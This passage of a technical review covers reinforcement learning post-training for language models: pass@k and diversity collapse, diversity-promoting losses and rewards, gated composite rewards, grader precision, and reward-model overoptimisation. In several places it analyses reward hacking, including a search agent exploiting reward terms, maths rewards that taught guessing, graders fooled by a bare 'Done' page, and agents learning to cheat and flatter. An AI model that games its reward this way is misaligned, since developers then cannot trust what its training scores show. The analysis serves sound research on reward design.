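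The range does not shrink in every experiment. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B with ordinary GRPO, and its average pass@128 on four maths contests rose from 50.2% to 53.4%, though it fell slightly on two of them. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning applied directly to pretraining checkpoints raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the model had first learned from worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning raised only pass@1. But 32 attempts may be too few to show whether the range shrinks, since some of the reversals Yue and colleagues found appeared only at higher k.

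Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, explains how training can lose solutions without ever penalising them. A base model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. But a training group of eight answers has a 92% chance of containing no correct one, in which case GRPO gets no training signal from the group. Updates from easier problems change the same weights and may eliminate the rare solution before training has reinforced it.

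Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, agree that pass@256 falls but argue that this doesn't show a failure to learn. If each answer to a problem is correct with probability p, the slope of pass@k with respect to p is k(1 − p)^(k−1). For k = 256, the slope is 256 at p = 0 and practically zero at p = 1/8. Once one answer in eight is correct, more training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it still concentrates the model on the solutions it already produces most often. Most updates are on such problems, so pass@256 would tend to fall even if the model were also learning to solve new ones.

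To test this, Chen and colleagues followed the problems that a 7-billion-parameter base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Early in ordinary training, the model began solving some of them, but it stopped solving a larger number of other problems. The gains are not conclusive, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts still has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. In a second experiment, which gives better evidence, the researchers trained only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues against pure sharpening.

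The newest evidence, from November 2026, favours sharpening. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed the model's final output probabilities but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. Neither result rebuts the argument of Chen and colleagues, because the first is the kind of overall decline they predict and the second concerns one narrow skill.

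Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so any base model would eventually solve any problem. Training can therefore only take a model beyond its base model in the sense of solving problems the base model doesn't solve in a given number of attempts, and the experiment on failed problems met that standard. After ordinary reinforcement learning, a model does usually seem to lose some of its rare solutions. There is much less support for the stronger claim that reinforcement learning can't teach a model anything new, and the main experiments behind that claim used models of at most 32 billion parameters.

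### When one good answer is enough

A lower pass@256 often doesn't matter. A doctor will read only one list of side effects for each patient. Extra attempts are also worth little without a way to recognise the right one. Someone who picks at random from ten of model A's answers is still right only 30% of the time, so model B is the better choice. Yue and colleagues themselves use pass@k to probe what a model can do, not to measure its practical value. *AGPO* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to search advertising at the Chinese retailer JD, accepts the sharpening view but still treats pass@1 as the metric to improve and pass@k as one to protect.

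Sharpening is also far from complete. Yue and colleagues tried six reinforcement learning algorithms, and each left the trained model's pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

A wide range of answers matters more when a program can easily check many attempts, as software tests do, or when users want variety for its own sake. It also matters to developers who plan further reinforcement learning, which needs occasional successes to reinforce.

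### Why raising the temperature can fail

The obvious way to get more variety is to raise the temperature, a sampling setting that makes the model's token probabilities more even as it increases. At temperature t, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results to add up to 1.

*Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) shows why raising the temperature can backfire. At most points in a text, only a tiny fraction of the vocabulary makes sense. Suppose 20 plausible tokens share 99.9% of the probability equally, and 99,980 implausible ones share the remaining 0.1% equally. At a temperature of 1.5, the implausible tokens get 15% of the probability, and at 2 they get 69%. The plausible tokens were already equally likely, so the higher temperature adds errors but no useful variety. In the paper's experiments, recall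 sometimes rose a little with temperature but eventually fell.

Developers usually limit the damage from the least likely tokens by excluding them before sampling, but this doesn't bring back solutions that training has made very unlikely. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its outputs were as unpredictable as the base model's, pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

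Peeperkorn and colleagues mix the tuned model's token probabilities with the base model's, considering only tokens that are reasonably likely under the tuned model. On stories, this raised recall, a measure of variety, for all five models without lowering precision, although other measures of variety did not improve for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains were modest, and the method requires running two models at once.

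### Losses that favour recall

Verine and colleagues also changed the loss in supervised fine-tuning. Their c-Div loss multiplies each token's usual loss by q^(1−α), where q is the probability the model currently assigns to that token. With α = 1.4, a token with 1% probability gets 6.3 times its usual weight and one with 50% gets 1.3 times, so training concentrates on low-probability tokens. Their λ-PR loss skips tokens whose probability is already above a cut-off.

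| Model and task | Loss | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, stories | Ordinary | 81.4 | 8.9 |
| | c-Div | 54.2 | 11.9 |
| | λ-PR | 81.3 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, stories | Ordinary | 77.4 | 8.1 |
| | λ-PR | 59.9 | 19.0 |
| OLMo 1B, code | Ordinary | 42.0 | 36.6 |
| | c-Div | 30.1 | 46.1 |

λ-PR cost OLMo almost no precision on stories, but it cost Llama 17.5 points. The code results need care, because there precision means pass@1 and recall means pass@100 minus pass@1. Adding the two columns gives pass@100, which fell from 78.6% to 76.2%. The apparent gain in recall came entirely from a lower pass@1, and c-Div made the model worse with one attempt and with a hundred. By this definition, a model that solved every problem at the first attempt would have a recall of zero.

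An 8-billion-parameter Llama model did benefit from c-Div on the same code task. Its pass@100 rose from 47.8% to 51.6%, while its pass@1 fell only from 8.8% to 8.2%. Verine and colleagues acknowledge that the new losses can be less stable than the ordinary one.

### Training on several responses per prompt

A developer can keep the ordinary loss and change the data. Most fine-tuning sets pair each prompt with one response, even when many would be good. Amin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Mode Lottery*, work out when it pays to include more. With N prompts and K responses to each, the variance of the measured training loss is

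V_prompt / N + V_response / (N × K)

V_prompt is the variance in average loss between prompts, and V_response is the variance in loss between responses to the same prompt. Sampling more responses per prompt shrinks only the V_response term, so the benefit levels off. For a fixed budget, the best number of responses per prompt is K = √[(V_response / V_prompt) × (cost of a prompt / cost of a response)].

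If a prompt costs ten times as much as a response, the best number of responses per prompt is about 3.3 for a set of programming problems but only 1.1 to 1.2 for two sets of chat data, where one is enough. Going from one response to two lowered the measured loss on unseen responses by 10.1% for the programming problems and by less than 2% for the chat data.

The results also depend on which responses the developer keeps. Choosing them at random matched the reference responses best. Keeping only the responses the reward model scored highest gave the highest reward but the least variety, because it trains the model on whichever kind of answer scores best.

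### Rewarding variety

Reinforcement learning can reward variety directly. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to decide whether two responses mean the same thing. A response's diversity score is the fraction of other responses in its group that differ from it. Training multiplies this score by the quality reward, so a wrong answer gets no reward even if it is unusual. If seven of eight correct maths solutions use one method and the eighth uses another, the seven score 1/7 each and the eighth scores 1. Only the eighth is above the group's average, so training makes that solution more likely and the common one less likely.

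GRPO on quality alone cut the average number of distinct answers that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave to open-ended prompts from 5.28 to 2.08, while the combined reward raised it to 5.49. The combined reward also did better than GRPO on most quality tests. On the maths contests, Qwen3-4B's average pass@1 was 26.9% with the combined reward and 23.4% with GRPO, and its pass@128 was 61.0% and 53.4% respectively.

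The method needs a trained classifier. Li and colleagues tried a simpler substitute, rewarding unusual four-word sequences, but the maths model switched languages or added remarks about how hard the problem was, and its pass@1 fell slightly below GRPO's. With the classifier-based reward, the Llama model's win rate on a set of hard prompts was 31.1%, against 33.9% for GRPO, though the margins of error overlap. One of the paper's examples shows a possible side effect. A user asks for a single shop that sells wallets, with no explanation. The original 70-billion-parameter model answers "Amazon" all four times. The trained model names three different shops in four answers, but adds a long justification each time.

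### Training for pass@k directly

A developer who knows that users will sample k answers can train for pass@k. In effect, this multiplies the usual update for each problem by k(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the model's chance of solving it in one attempt. For k = 8, the multiplier is 3.8 for a problem the model solves 10% of the time and 0.06 for one it solves half the time. Training then does almost nothing to make the model more reliable on problems it already solves half the time, even though that would raise pass@1.

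A second difficulty is that the multiplier is largest for problems the model almost never solves, where the sampled answers usually include no success to reinforce. Chen and colleagues cite Yu (2025), who argues that pass@k is better as a diagnostic than as a training objective.

The paper's method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), avoids this by penalising wrong answers even when every answer in the group is wrong. It estimates each problem's multiplier from eight sampled answers, allowing for the uncertainty of such a small sample. With k set to 16, a problem with no correct answers gets a multiplier of 6.0, a problem with one gets 2.1, and a problem with four or more gets none. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on an easier and a harder maths benchmark.

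| | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| BBG | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

BBG kept most of GRPO's gain in pass@1 without narrowing the range of answers as GRPO did. The ten-point rise in pass@256 on AIME amounts to only three more problems solved, since the contest has 30.

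Zhou recommends nearly the opposite treatment for the hardest problems. If all eight of the base model's answers to a prompt are wrong, Zhou's method stops ordinary training on that prompt and only penalises KL divergence from the base model. This also improved both pass@1 and pass@256 compared with GRPO, in experiments with three random seeds. Applying a KL penalty to every prompt may not have the same effect. When Yue and colleagues did this with a small penalty, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower than without it.

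## Building a training signal that is harder to game

When one measure leaves out something that matters, the obvious remedy is to add another that covers it. The formula that combines them determines how much the model can lose on one measure and make up on another, and training tends to favour whichever trade-off raises the combined score most easily.

### Weighted sums

For the hospital's model, a weighted sum could be

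reward = precision + w × recall

Fine-tuning raised that model's precision from 0.75 to 0.95 and lowered its recall from 0.60 to 0.38. Under the sum, the original version scores higher only if w is above 0.91. The sum penalises lost recall, but a large enough gain in precision can still outweigh the penalty.

This is most dangerous when one term is much easier to raise than the others. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book subtitled *What Broke & Why*, describes a 4-billion-parameter model that answered factual questions by searching an index of Wikipedia. A score for correct answers couldn't distinguish an agent that searched and read from one that guessed from memory and was right just as often. Verma therefore added four terms to the reward:

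reward = F1 + w_g × grounding − w_c × cost − w_r × redundancy − w_a × invalid actions

F1 here measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the reference answer. Grounding measures how much of the answer appears in the passages the agent retrieved. The three penalties are for the number of searches, repeated or near-identical searches, and malformed commands.

At step 500, the agent's answers exactly matched the reference on 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000, the training score had reached about 0.50 and grounding about 88%, but exact match had fallen to 19.9%. If these figures come from Verma's early tests, which used about 36 questions per dataset, the size of the fall is uncertain. The run collapsed at step 1,302, with outputs so long they hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, and the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

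Verma says the agent had learned to search a lot, but the log for step 1,000 shows about one search per question. That fits the penalty on searches better, and searching so little would have hurt accuracy on questions that need two or three searches.

Verma blames the form of the reward, because every term counts whether or not the answer is right. Suppose all eight answers in a GRPO group are wrong, but four of them draw on the retrieved passages. F1 is zero for all eight, so if the penalties are equal, only the grounding term differs, and the four grounded answers get an advantage of +1 while the rest get −1. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, these advantages are the same whether the weight on grounding is 0.5 or 0.01. Without the division, they would shrink with the weight but not disappear. Lowering the weights is therefore a poor defence on questions the model can't yet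 answer.

The second collapse shows that the length limit was not the only problem, but it doesn't prove that the linear sum was to blame. When Verma later reran the linear sum for comparison, performance declined but the run did not collapse. That run probably included a technique for keeping outputs varied that the first one lacked, so the optimiser may have contributed to the collapse.

### Floors

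A constraint sets a limit that no gain elsewhere can buy off. For the hospital, it might be

maximise precision, subject to recall ≥ 0.60

The fine-tuned model has a recall of 0.38, so it fails however precise it is. A developer can apply this rule directly when choosing between finished models. During training, a standard method is to give recall a weight λ that depends on how far the model is from the floor:

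reward = precision + λ × recall

new λ = max(0, λ + step × (0.60 − average recall))

λ keeps growing while recall is below the floor of 0.60. Once recall is above the floor, λ shrinks towards zero and training can favour precision again. With a step of 0.1 and recall stuck at 0.38, each update adds only 0.022, so λ takes about 41 updates to rise from zero to 0.91, the value at which the original model would score higher. A larger step reacts faster but can make precision and recall swing back and forth.

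Setting a minimum recall still requires counting the side effects the model misses. The minimum also has to apply to average recall across records, because recall on a record with one side effect can only be 0 or 1. An average of 0.60 could hide a recall of 0.9 on common side effects and 0.1 on rare ones. A minimum also doesn't reward the model for any improvement in recall beyond it.

A constraint also protects only what it measures, which is why controlling for length wasn't enough to keep Chen and colleagues' factual answers helpful.

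### Paying secondary rewards only for correct answers

Verma's solution was to multiply the secondary terms by a gate that depends on correctness:

gate = F1 × σ(F1)

reward = F1 + gate × (w_g × grounding − w_c × cost − w_r × redundancy − w_a × invalid actions)

Here σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry formula, so σ(0) is 0.5 and σ(1) is 0.731. The gate has no learned parameters. In the table, the secondary terms sum to +0.3 for a well-behaved answer and −0.3 for a badly behaved one.

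| F1 | Gate | Sum, good behaviour | Sum, bad behaviour | Gated, good behaviour | Gated, bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.311 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 1.30 | 0.70 | 1.22 | 0.78 |

Under the plain sum, a half-right answer with good behaviour (0.80) scores higher than a right answer with bad behaviour (0.70), and a wrong answer with good behaviour (0.30) scores higher than a half-right one with bad behaviour (0.20). The gate reverses both orderings. If all eight answers in a group have an F1 of zero, they all get the same reward, so the update no longer pushes the model towards wrong answers that are grounded.

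Verma prefers a smooth gate to a yes-or-no one partly because a smooth gate gives a nearly correct answer some credit for good behaviour. Verma also argues that it keeps the reward differentiable, but GRPO doesn't require this, because it uses only the reward's value and differentiates the model's token probabilities.

The gate leaves several gaps:

- The weights still matter for partly right answers. If the secondary terms ranged from −1 to +1, a half-right answer with good behaviour would earn 0.81 and a right answer with bad behaviour only 0.27.
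- The correctness score can be gamed too. If the reference answer is "Paris", the answer "Paris or London" has one correct word out of three, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.5. It opens the gate 43% as far as a correct answer does.
- At an F1 of zero the penalties vanish along with the rewards. A wrong answer after twenty identical searches costs no more than a wrong answer after one.
- If almost every answer is wrong, the gate stays shut and the secondary terms teach the model nothing.

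A developer could penalise searches even when the answer is wrong, to deter pointless ones. But then, in a group where every answer is wrong, the attempts with the fewest searches would score highest, and the model might learn to give up early on the questions that need the most searching.

When correct answers are too rare for the gate to open, Verma recommends doing supervised fine-tuning first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier questions. The search agent avoided this problem because it earned partial credit under F1 scoring on a meaningful fraction of its attempts.

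### What the ablations support

To find out which parts of the design mattered, Verma changed them one at a time. Four of these ablations, which altered the reward's structure or the optimiser, produced results:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| F1 alone, with no secondary terms | Collapsed and searched needlessly; Verma stopped it around step 600 |
| Linear sum instead of the gate | Survived but declined |
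| Gate held at a constant value | The worst of the four, according to Verma |
| Gate kept, but without Clip-Cov, a technique for keeping outputs varied | Survived, but with erratic scores and worse results on questions needing several searches |

The collapse of the F1-only run shows that a simple, checkable reward isn't necessarily safe. The agent made many more searches than it needed, without becoming more accurate. An extra search occasionally helps and F1 doesn't penalise it, so nothing in the reward limited the number of searches. Verma suggests asking, for each term in the reward, how the model could exploit its absence.

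Verma attributes the collapse to the use of a single reward, which pushes training in only one direction and leaves nothing to learn from once it stops varying. Several unrelated terms are unlikely to stop varying at once. With the gate, this benefit can only come from questions the model can at least partly answer. If all eight answers are right, F1 alone gives no signal, but the gated reward still favours the better-behaved ones. If all eight are completely wrong, neither reward gives a signal. Even when a signal remains, it may not be useful, as the linear sum showed.

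The constant gate is harder to interpret. If it multiplies the secondary terms by a fixed number, the result is another linear sum with different weights. It would be odd for that sum to do worse than the original one, unless the weights matter more than Verma thinks.

The experiments that removed one secondary term at a time are incomplete. The run without grounding ran out of memory around step 618, but by then it was doing badly enough that Verma thought grounding was essential. Verma paused the run without the search penalty around step 250, and the run without the redundancy penalty never started. The evidence therefore supports having *some* secondary terms much more strongly than it supports any particular one.

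The gated agent's final scores don't show clearly how much the gate helped. In a standardised test, the agent averaged 28.2% exact match over six benchmarks, compared with 33.9% for a published 3-billion-parameter search agent. Two larger tests of its best version gave 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma hasn't been able to reconcile these results. The linear-sum agent had reached 26.8% before its decline. The tests differ, but these figures suggest that the gate did more to prevent a decline than to raise the peak score.

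Raising the agent's turn limit to four was a much simpler change than any of the reward designs, and it had a larger effect. The agent had been running out of turns on questions that needed several searches, and the higher limit improved accuracy on these by about 15 points. The legal model's 256-token limit caused a similar problem, so it makes sense to check such limits before redesigning a reward.

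### Weights that change during training

Another option is to reduce a term's weight as the model gets better at it. If each measure runs from 0 to 1, a simple rule is

weight = starting weight × (1 − recent average of the measure)

At step 1,000, the search agent scored about 88% on grounding and 19.9% on exact match. This weighting would have cut the weight on grounding to 12% of its starting value and the weight on exact match to 80%. Training effort would have moved towards exact match, which had more room to improve.

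Under this rule, the model can still earn reward for a well-grounded wrong answer. In a group where all answers are wrong, GRPO gives that answer the same advantage however small the weight on grounding. The model may also go back to giving ungrounded answers once grounding earns little reward. If one measure can't improve, perhaps because its labels are noisy, it ends up with most of the weight.

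Changing the weights on the measures during training also makes the reward curve harder to interpret. A reward of 0.5 at step 500 no longer means the same thing as a reward of 0.5 at step 2,000, so the developer has to log each measure separately.

Verma's gate is a kind of changing weight. It multiplies the secondary terms by 0.11 for an answer with an F1 of 0.2 and by 0.39 for one with an F1 of 0.6, so behaviour counts for more as the agent becomes more accurate. The poor result with a constant gate is some evidence that varying the weight helps, but Verma didn't test a schedule that lowers weights as measures saturate.

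### Fifty rewards compared

Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) tried many secondary rewards on the same task in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*. A language model, Kimi K2, wrote 50 reward functions in five rounds, and after each round it received a ranking of all the functions tested so far. For each function, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 500 steps and tested it on 1,319 grade-school maths word problems from GSM8K.

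Every run also used three base rewards. Two checked the format, and the third gave 3 points for the exact answer and deducted 1.5 for a wrong one, with partial credit for near misses. The baseline is a model trained on only these three rewards.

The ranking used F1, counting wrong answers as false positives and missing or unreadable ones as false negatives. Under these definitions, F1 equals 2a / (1 + a), where a is ordinary accuracy, so ranking by F1 gives the same order as ranking by accuracy.

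| Reward added to the three base rewards | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.609 | 43.8% |
| Up to 3 points for writing three or more lines of reasoning | 0.787 | 64.9% |
| +3 for reasoning of 100 to 400 characters, otherwise −1 | 0.172 | 9.4% |
| −1 if the correct answer appears in the reasoning, otherwise +1 | 0.105 | 5.5% |
| +5 for a correct answer with at most 30 words of reasoning, less for longer correct answers | 0.059 | 3.0% |

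Each of the three failures began with an understandable aim. The length range was meant to prevent rambling, but it cut off the working on harder problems. The reward for leaving out the correct answer was meant to stop the model from copying it into the reasoning, but it taught the model to avoid the right number while working and then guess. The reward for brief correct answers led the model to write almost no reasoning and then give an arbitrary number.

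Ahmadi and colleagues blame strong penalties with no correctness gate. That fits two of the failures, but the worst reward included a bonus only for correct answers. A correctness gate doesn't help much if the rewarded behaviour makes correct answers harder to reach. They also recommend keeping the base rewards on for protection, but those rewards were on in all three failed runs.

Under the second-worst reward, leaving format aside, a right answer whose number appears in the reasoning earns 3 − 1 = 2 points, while a clearly wrong answer that avoids the number earns −1.5 + 1 = −0.5. The right answer still scores 2.5 points more, but accuracy fell to 5.5%. This may be because the secondary reward alone decides the update when all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong. It is necessary to check that a good answer outscores a bad one, but this doesn't show that training will reach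 the good one.

Ahmadi and colleagues found no sign of simple padding under the most successful reward, even though it was ungated and any three lines of text would earn the full bonus. The trained model averaged about six lines, and its correct answers had more lines and more arithmetic than its wrong ones. The low cap probably helped, because once nearly every answer has at least three lines, they get the same bonus, which cancels out within each GRPO group. A penalty that conflicts with solving the problem never cancels out in this way.

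Adding more rewards made little further difference. The best combination, with five added rewards, reached 66.0% accuracy, and its margin of error overlaps with that of the best single addition. Five rewards chosen at random gave 2.4% accuracy. The researchers take this as evidence that ranking the candidates drives the gain, but the random set included the worst reward, so the result mainly shows that one bad term can ruin a sum of eight. About 28% of random sets of five would include at least one of the three rewards that failed.

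The size of the gains is less certain than the failures. The researchers ranked the rewards on the same test questions they used to report the results, which favours rewards that scored well by luck, although luck can't explain a gain of more than 20 points. Some of the gain may come from formatting. A more lenient way of reading answers raised the score of one combination of three added rewards from 58.5% to 67.7%, but the paper doesn't give the equivalent figure for the baseline.

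### The grader's own precision and recall

A gate is only as good as the grader that decides which answers are correct. The grader has a recall R, the share of successes it accepts, and a false-positive rate A, the share of failures it accepts. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Themis*, work out what these do to training in a simple case where the model either succeeds, with probability p, or fails:

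expected update towards success ∝ p × (1 − p) × (R − A)

grader's precision = p × R / [p × R + (1 − p) × A]

If R equals A, the grader accepts successes and failures at the same rate, and the model learns nothing on average. Precision also depends on p, so the same grader becomes less precise as tasks get harder. The table compares a lenient grader (R = 0.90, A = 0.10) with a strict one (R = 0.80, A = 0.02).

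| Model's success rate | Lenient grader's precision | Strict grader's precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 98% |
| 10% | 50% | 82% |
| 1% | 8% | 29% |

At a success rate of 10%, half the attempts that the lenient grader rewards are failures. Li and colleagues conclude that developers should accept somewhat lower recall in return for higher precision, as long as successes still earn rewards regularly.

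Their formula doesn't fully support this advice. R − A is 0.80 for the lenient grader and 0.78 for the strict one, so the lenient grader gives a slightly larger expected update. In this model, a percentage point of false positives does as much harm as a percentage point of missed successes.

The stronger argument for precision is that a grader's mistakes follow patterns. Suppose a grader accepts only 2% of failures overall but always accepts one kind, such as a page containing only the word "Done". That page earns 1, while a real success earns 0.8 on average. Training can then make the page more common, which raises the false-positive rate far above 2%. A missed success usually does less damage. If the grader rejects correct answers in an unusual style, the model learns to avoid that style, which narrows its range but doesn't teach it to fail.

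OS-Themis is a grader for agents that operate phones and computers. One language-model agent picks out the key steps in a recorded attempt, another checks the screenshots before and after each step, a reviewer looks for overlooked problems, and a judge decides whether the attempt succeeded. Li and colleagues tested versions of it on 700 successful and 709 failed attempts. The false-positive rates below are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

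| Version | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Recall minus false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 85.7% | 88.4% | 15% | 74 points |
| Reviewer that makes suggestions | 88.7% | 86.4% | 11% | 76 points |
| Reviewer that looks for flaws | 92.8% | 82.3% | 6% | 76 points |
| No judge; every key step must pass | 89.7% | 5.0% | 0.6% | 4 points |

The version without a judge is nearly as precise as the best one, but it accepts only one in twenty successes, so a model would have almost nothing to learn from. Choosing a grader by precision alone would therefore repeat the hospital's mistake.

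Li and colleagues also trained two agents with different graders and tested them on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks. The table shows the graders' error rates on phone tasks only, because those tasks are closest to what the agents did.

| Grader used in training | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | 4-billion-parameter agent | 8-billion-parameter agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no training) | – | – | – | 45.3% | 47.6% |
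| SEAgent | 85.7% | 18.4% | 3% | 47.8% | 50.0% |
| ZeroGUI | 79.3% | 89.8% | 26% | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| OS-Themis with an 8-billion-parameter model | 92.8% | 78.6% | 7% | 50.9% | 53.4% |

OS-Themis, which has few false positives and fairly high recall, gave the best results for both agents. The smaller agent did better with SEAgent, which misses four in five successes, than with ZeroGUI, which accepts a quarter of failures. The larger agent did better with ZeroGUI than with SEAgent. Differences of a point or two may be noise, so these results only mildly support prioritising precision. Supervised fine-tuning gave clearer evidence that false positives are harmful. Training on all 15,110 recorded attempts made both agents worse, while training on only the attempts OS-Themis accepted improved them by 6.9 and 5.0 points.

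A more accurate reward model does not always train a better language model. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), Chen, Zhu and colleagues found that moderately accurate reward models could produce better language models than the most accurate ones. Razin and colleagues offered an explanation in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025). Accuracy depends only on whether the reward model ranks answers correctly, but training also needs the scores to differ enough. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly but gives all of the language model's answers nearly the same score can train it more slowly than a less accurate one with more varied scores. GRPO partly offsets this by dividing by the standard deviation of the scores, but this also magnifies any noise in those small differences.

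### Simple or composite rewards

In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu argues that using reinforcement learning to maximise imperfect metrics, such as user approval, engagement and task-completion rates, has led to cheating, overconfidence and flattery in AI agents. The essay's key points recommend using simpler metrics that are harder to game and confining models to clearly defined domains such as legal work.

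Another economist, Joshua Gans, objects to the confinement. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026), he argues that it would hold back experimentation and that people can learn to manage AI's distortions as they appear. He also points out that a person always chooses what a machine-learning system optimises. That applies to a simple metric as much as to a composite one, since leaving something out of a reward is also a choice.

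Simple rewards do have practical advantages. A developer can work out by hand what behaviour a one-line reward favours, whereas each added term brings another weight to set and another way for the model to earn reward. A single unexamined term can do a lot of damage, as the random set of five maths rewards shows. Once the maths model had one good secondary reward, adding more helped little.

A simple reward can still be gamed. The search agent's F1-only reward measured the answer directly, with no judge to flatter, yet the agent learned to make pointless searches before the run collapsed. The legal model's reward was also simple, and working in a narrow domain didn't protect it from gaming.

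It is probably better to start with the simplest reward that checks the result, and to add a term only for a failure the developer has seen or has good reason to expect. Before a long run, the developer can check each new term by scoring a few hand-written answers, including a wrong answer with perfect behaviour and a right answer with bad behaviour. Short training runs with and without the term are also worthwhile, because the hand check would have missed the flaw in the reward that penalised reasoning for containing the correct answer. Each of Ahmadi and colleagues' 500-step trials took less than an hour on a single consumer graphics card.

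## Deciding how hard to optimise

Even a well-designed reward departs from the goal somewhere, so a developer also has to decide how hard to optimise it. Most later work on this question starts from an experiment in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people score outputs at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, whose scores are called the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with this model and used 90% of the labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They then optimised a language model against one proxy at a time, using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold reward, which was not used in the optimisation.

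On average, the gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. One prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Best-of-10 sampling selected "A sponge". Best-of-100 selected an answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold reward from 0.48 to −0.34. Best-of-30,000 selected an answer about potholes, with a gold reward of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. So the gold model makes mistakes too, and the experiment can't measure the damage from differences between the gold reward and what people want.

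### Where the gold reward peaks

Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas fit the results. Both use d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

best-of-n: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (α − β × log d)

Roughly, α reflects how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β reflects how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Both depend on the proxy and the optimisation method. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

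The formula given earlier for the KL divergence of best-of-n, log n − (n − 1)/n, follows from the selection rule. Let u be the share of the model's responses that score below a given response. Keeping the best of n makes that response n × u^(n − 1) times as likely as in ordinary sampling. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the responses kept, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, which gives the formula. For best-of-64, the result is 4.16 − 0.98, or about the 3.2 nats mentioned earlier, and each further doubling of n adds about 0.7. If the model often repeats the same response, the true KL divergence is lower.

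The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero, which is at d = α / 2β. The KL divergence there is α² / 4β², and the gold reward is α² / 4β. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α / 2β, the distance at the peak, as the maximum score.) If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the peak would be at a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about best-of-147. A better reward model that halved β would double the gold reward at the peak and quadruple the KL divergence there. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

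The formulas also show how much a developer loses by missing the peak:

| KL divergence relative to the peak | Share of the best gain, best-of-n | Share of the best gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| Half | 91% | 95% |
| At the peak | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |

Stopping at half the ideal KL divergence loses less than a tenth of the gain, while going to four times the ideal with best-of-n loses all of it. A developer who is unsure of the ideal should therefore err towards less optimisation.

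Reinforcement learning needs a larger KL divergence budget than best-of-n, because it used far more KL divergence both to improve the model and to overoptimise it. In settings such as summarisation, OpenAI could typically reach about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective began to fall.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More comparisons helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies did little better than chance. The comparisons had to be different ones, since training four times on the same 2,000 didn't help as training on 8,000 did. The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

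### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed one. Their model treats the gold rewards of possible responses as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. A developer has M comparisons and a KL budget of K, and any given prompt makes a share p of all possible responses suitable. The average gain in gold reward then satisfies

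gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Leaving constants aside, the gain grows with the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller.

The proof bounds the gain once for the KL budget and once for the data. For the KL budget it uses a standard inequality: the average of any quantity f under the new model is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old model. Let f be t times the response's gold reward above the average, where t is any positive number. The old model chooses without regard to the gold reward, so the logarithm is at most t²σ² / 2. Dividing by t gives

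gain ≤ K / t + tσ² / 2

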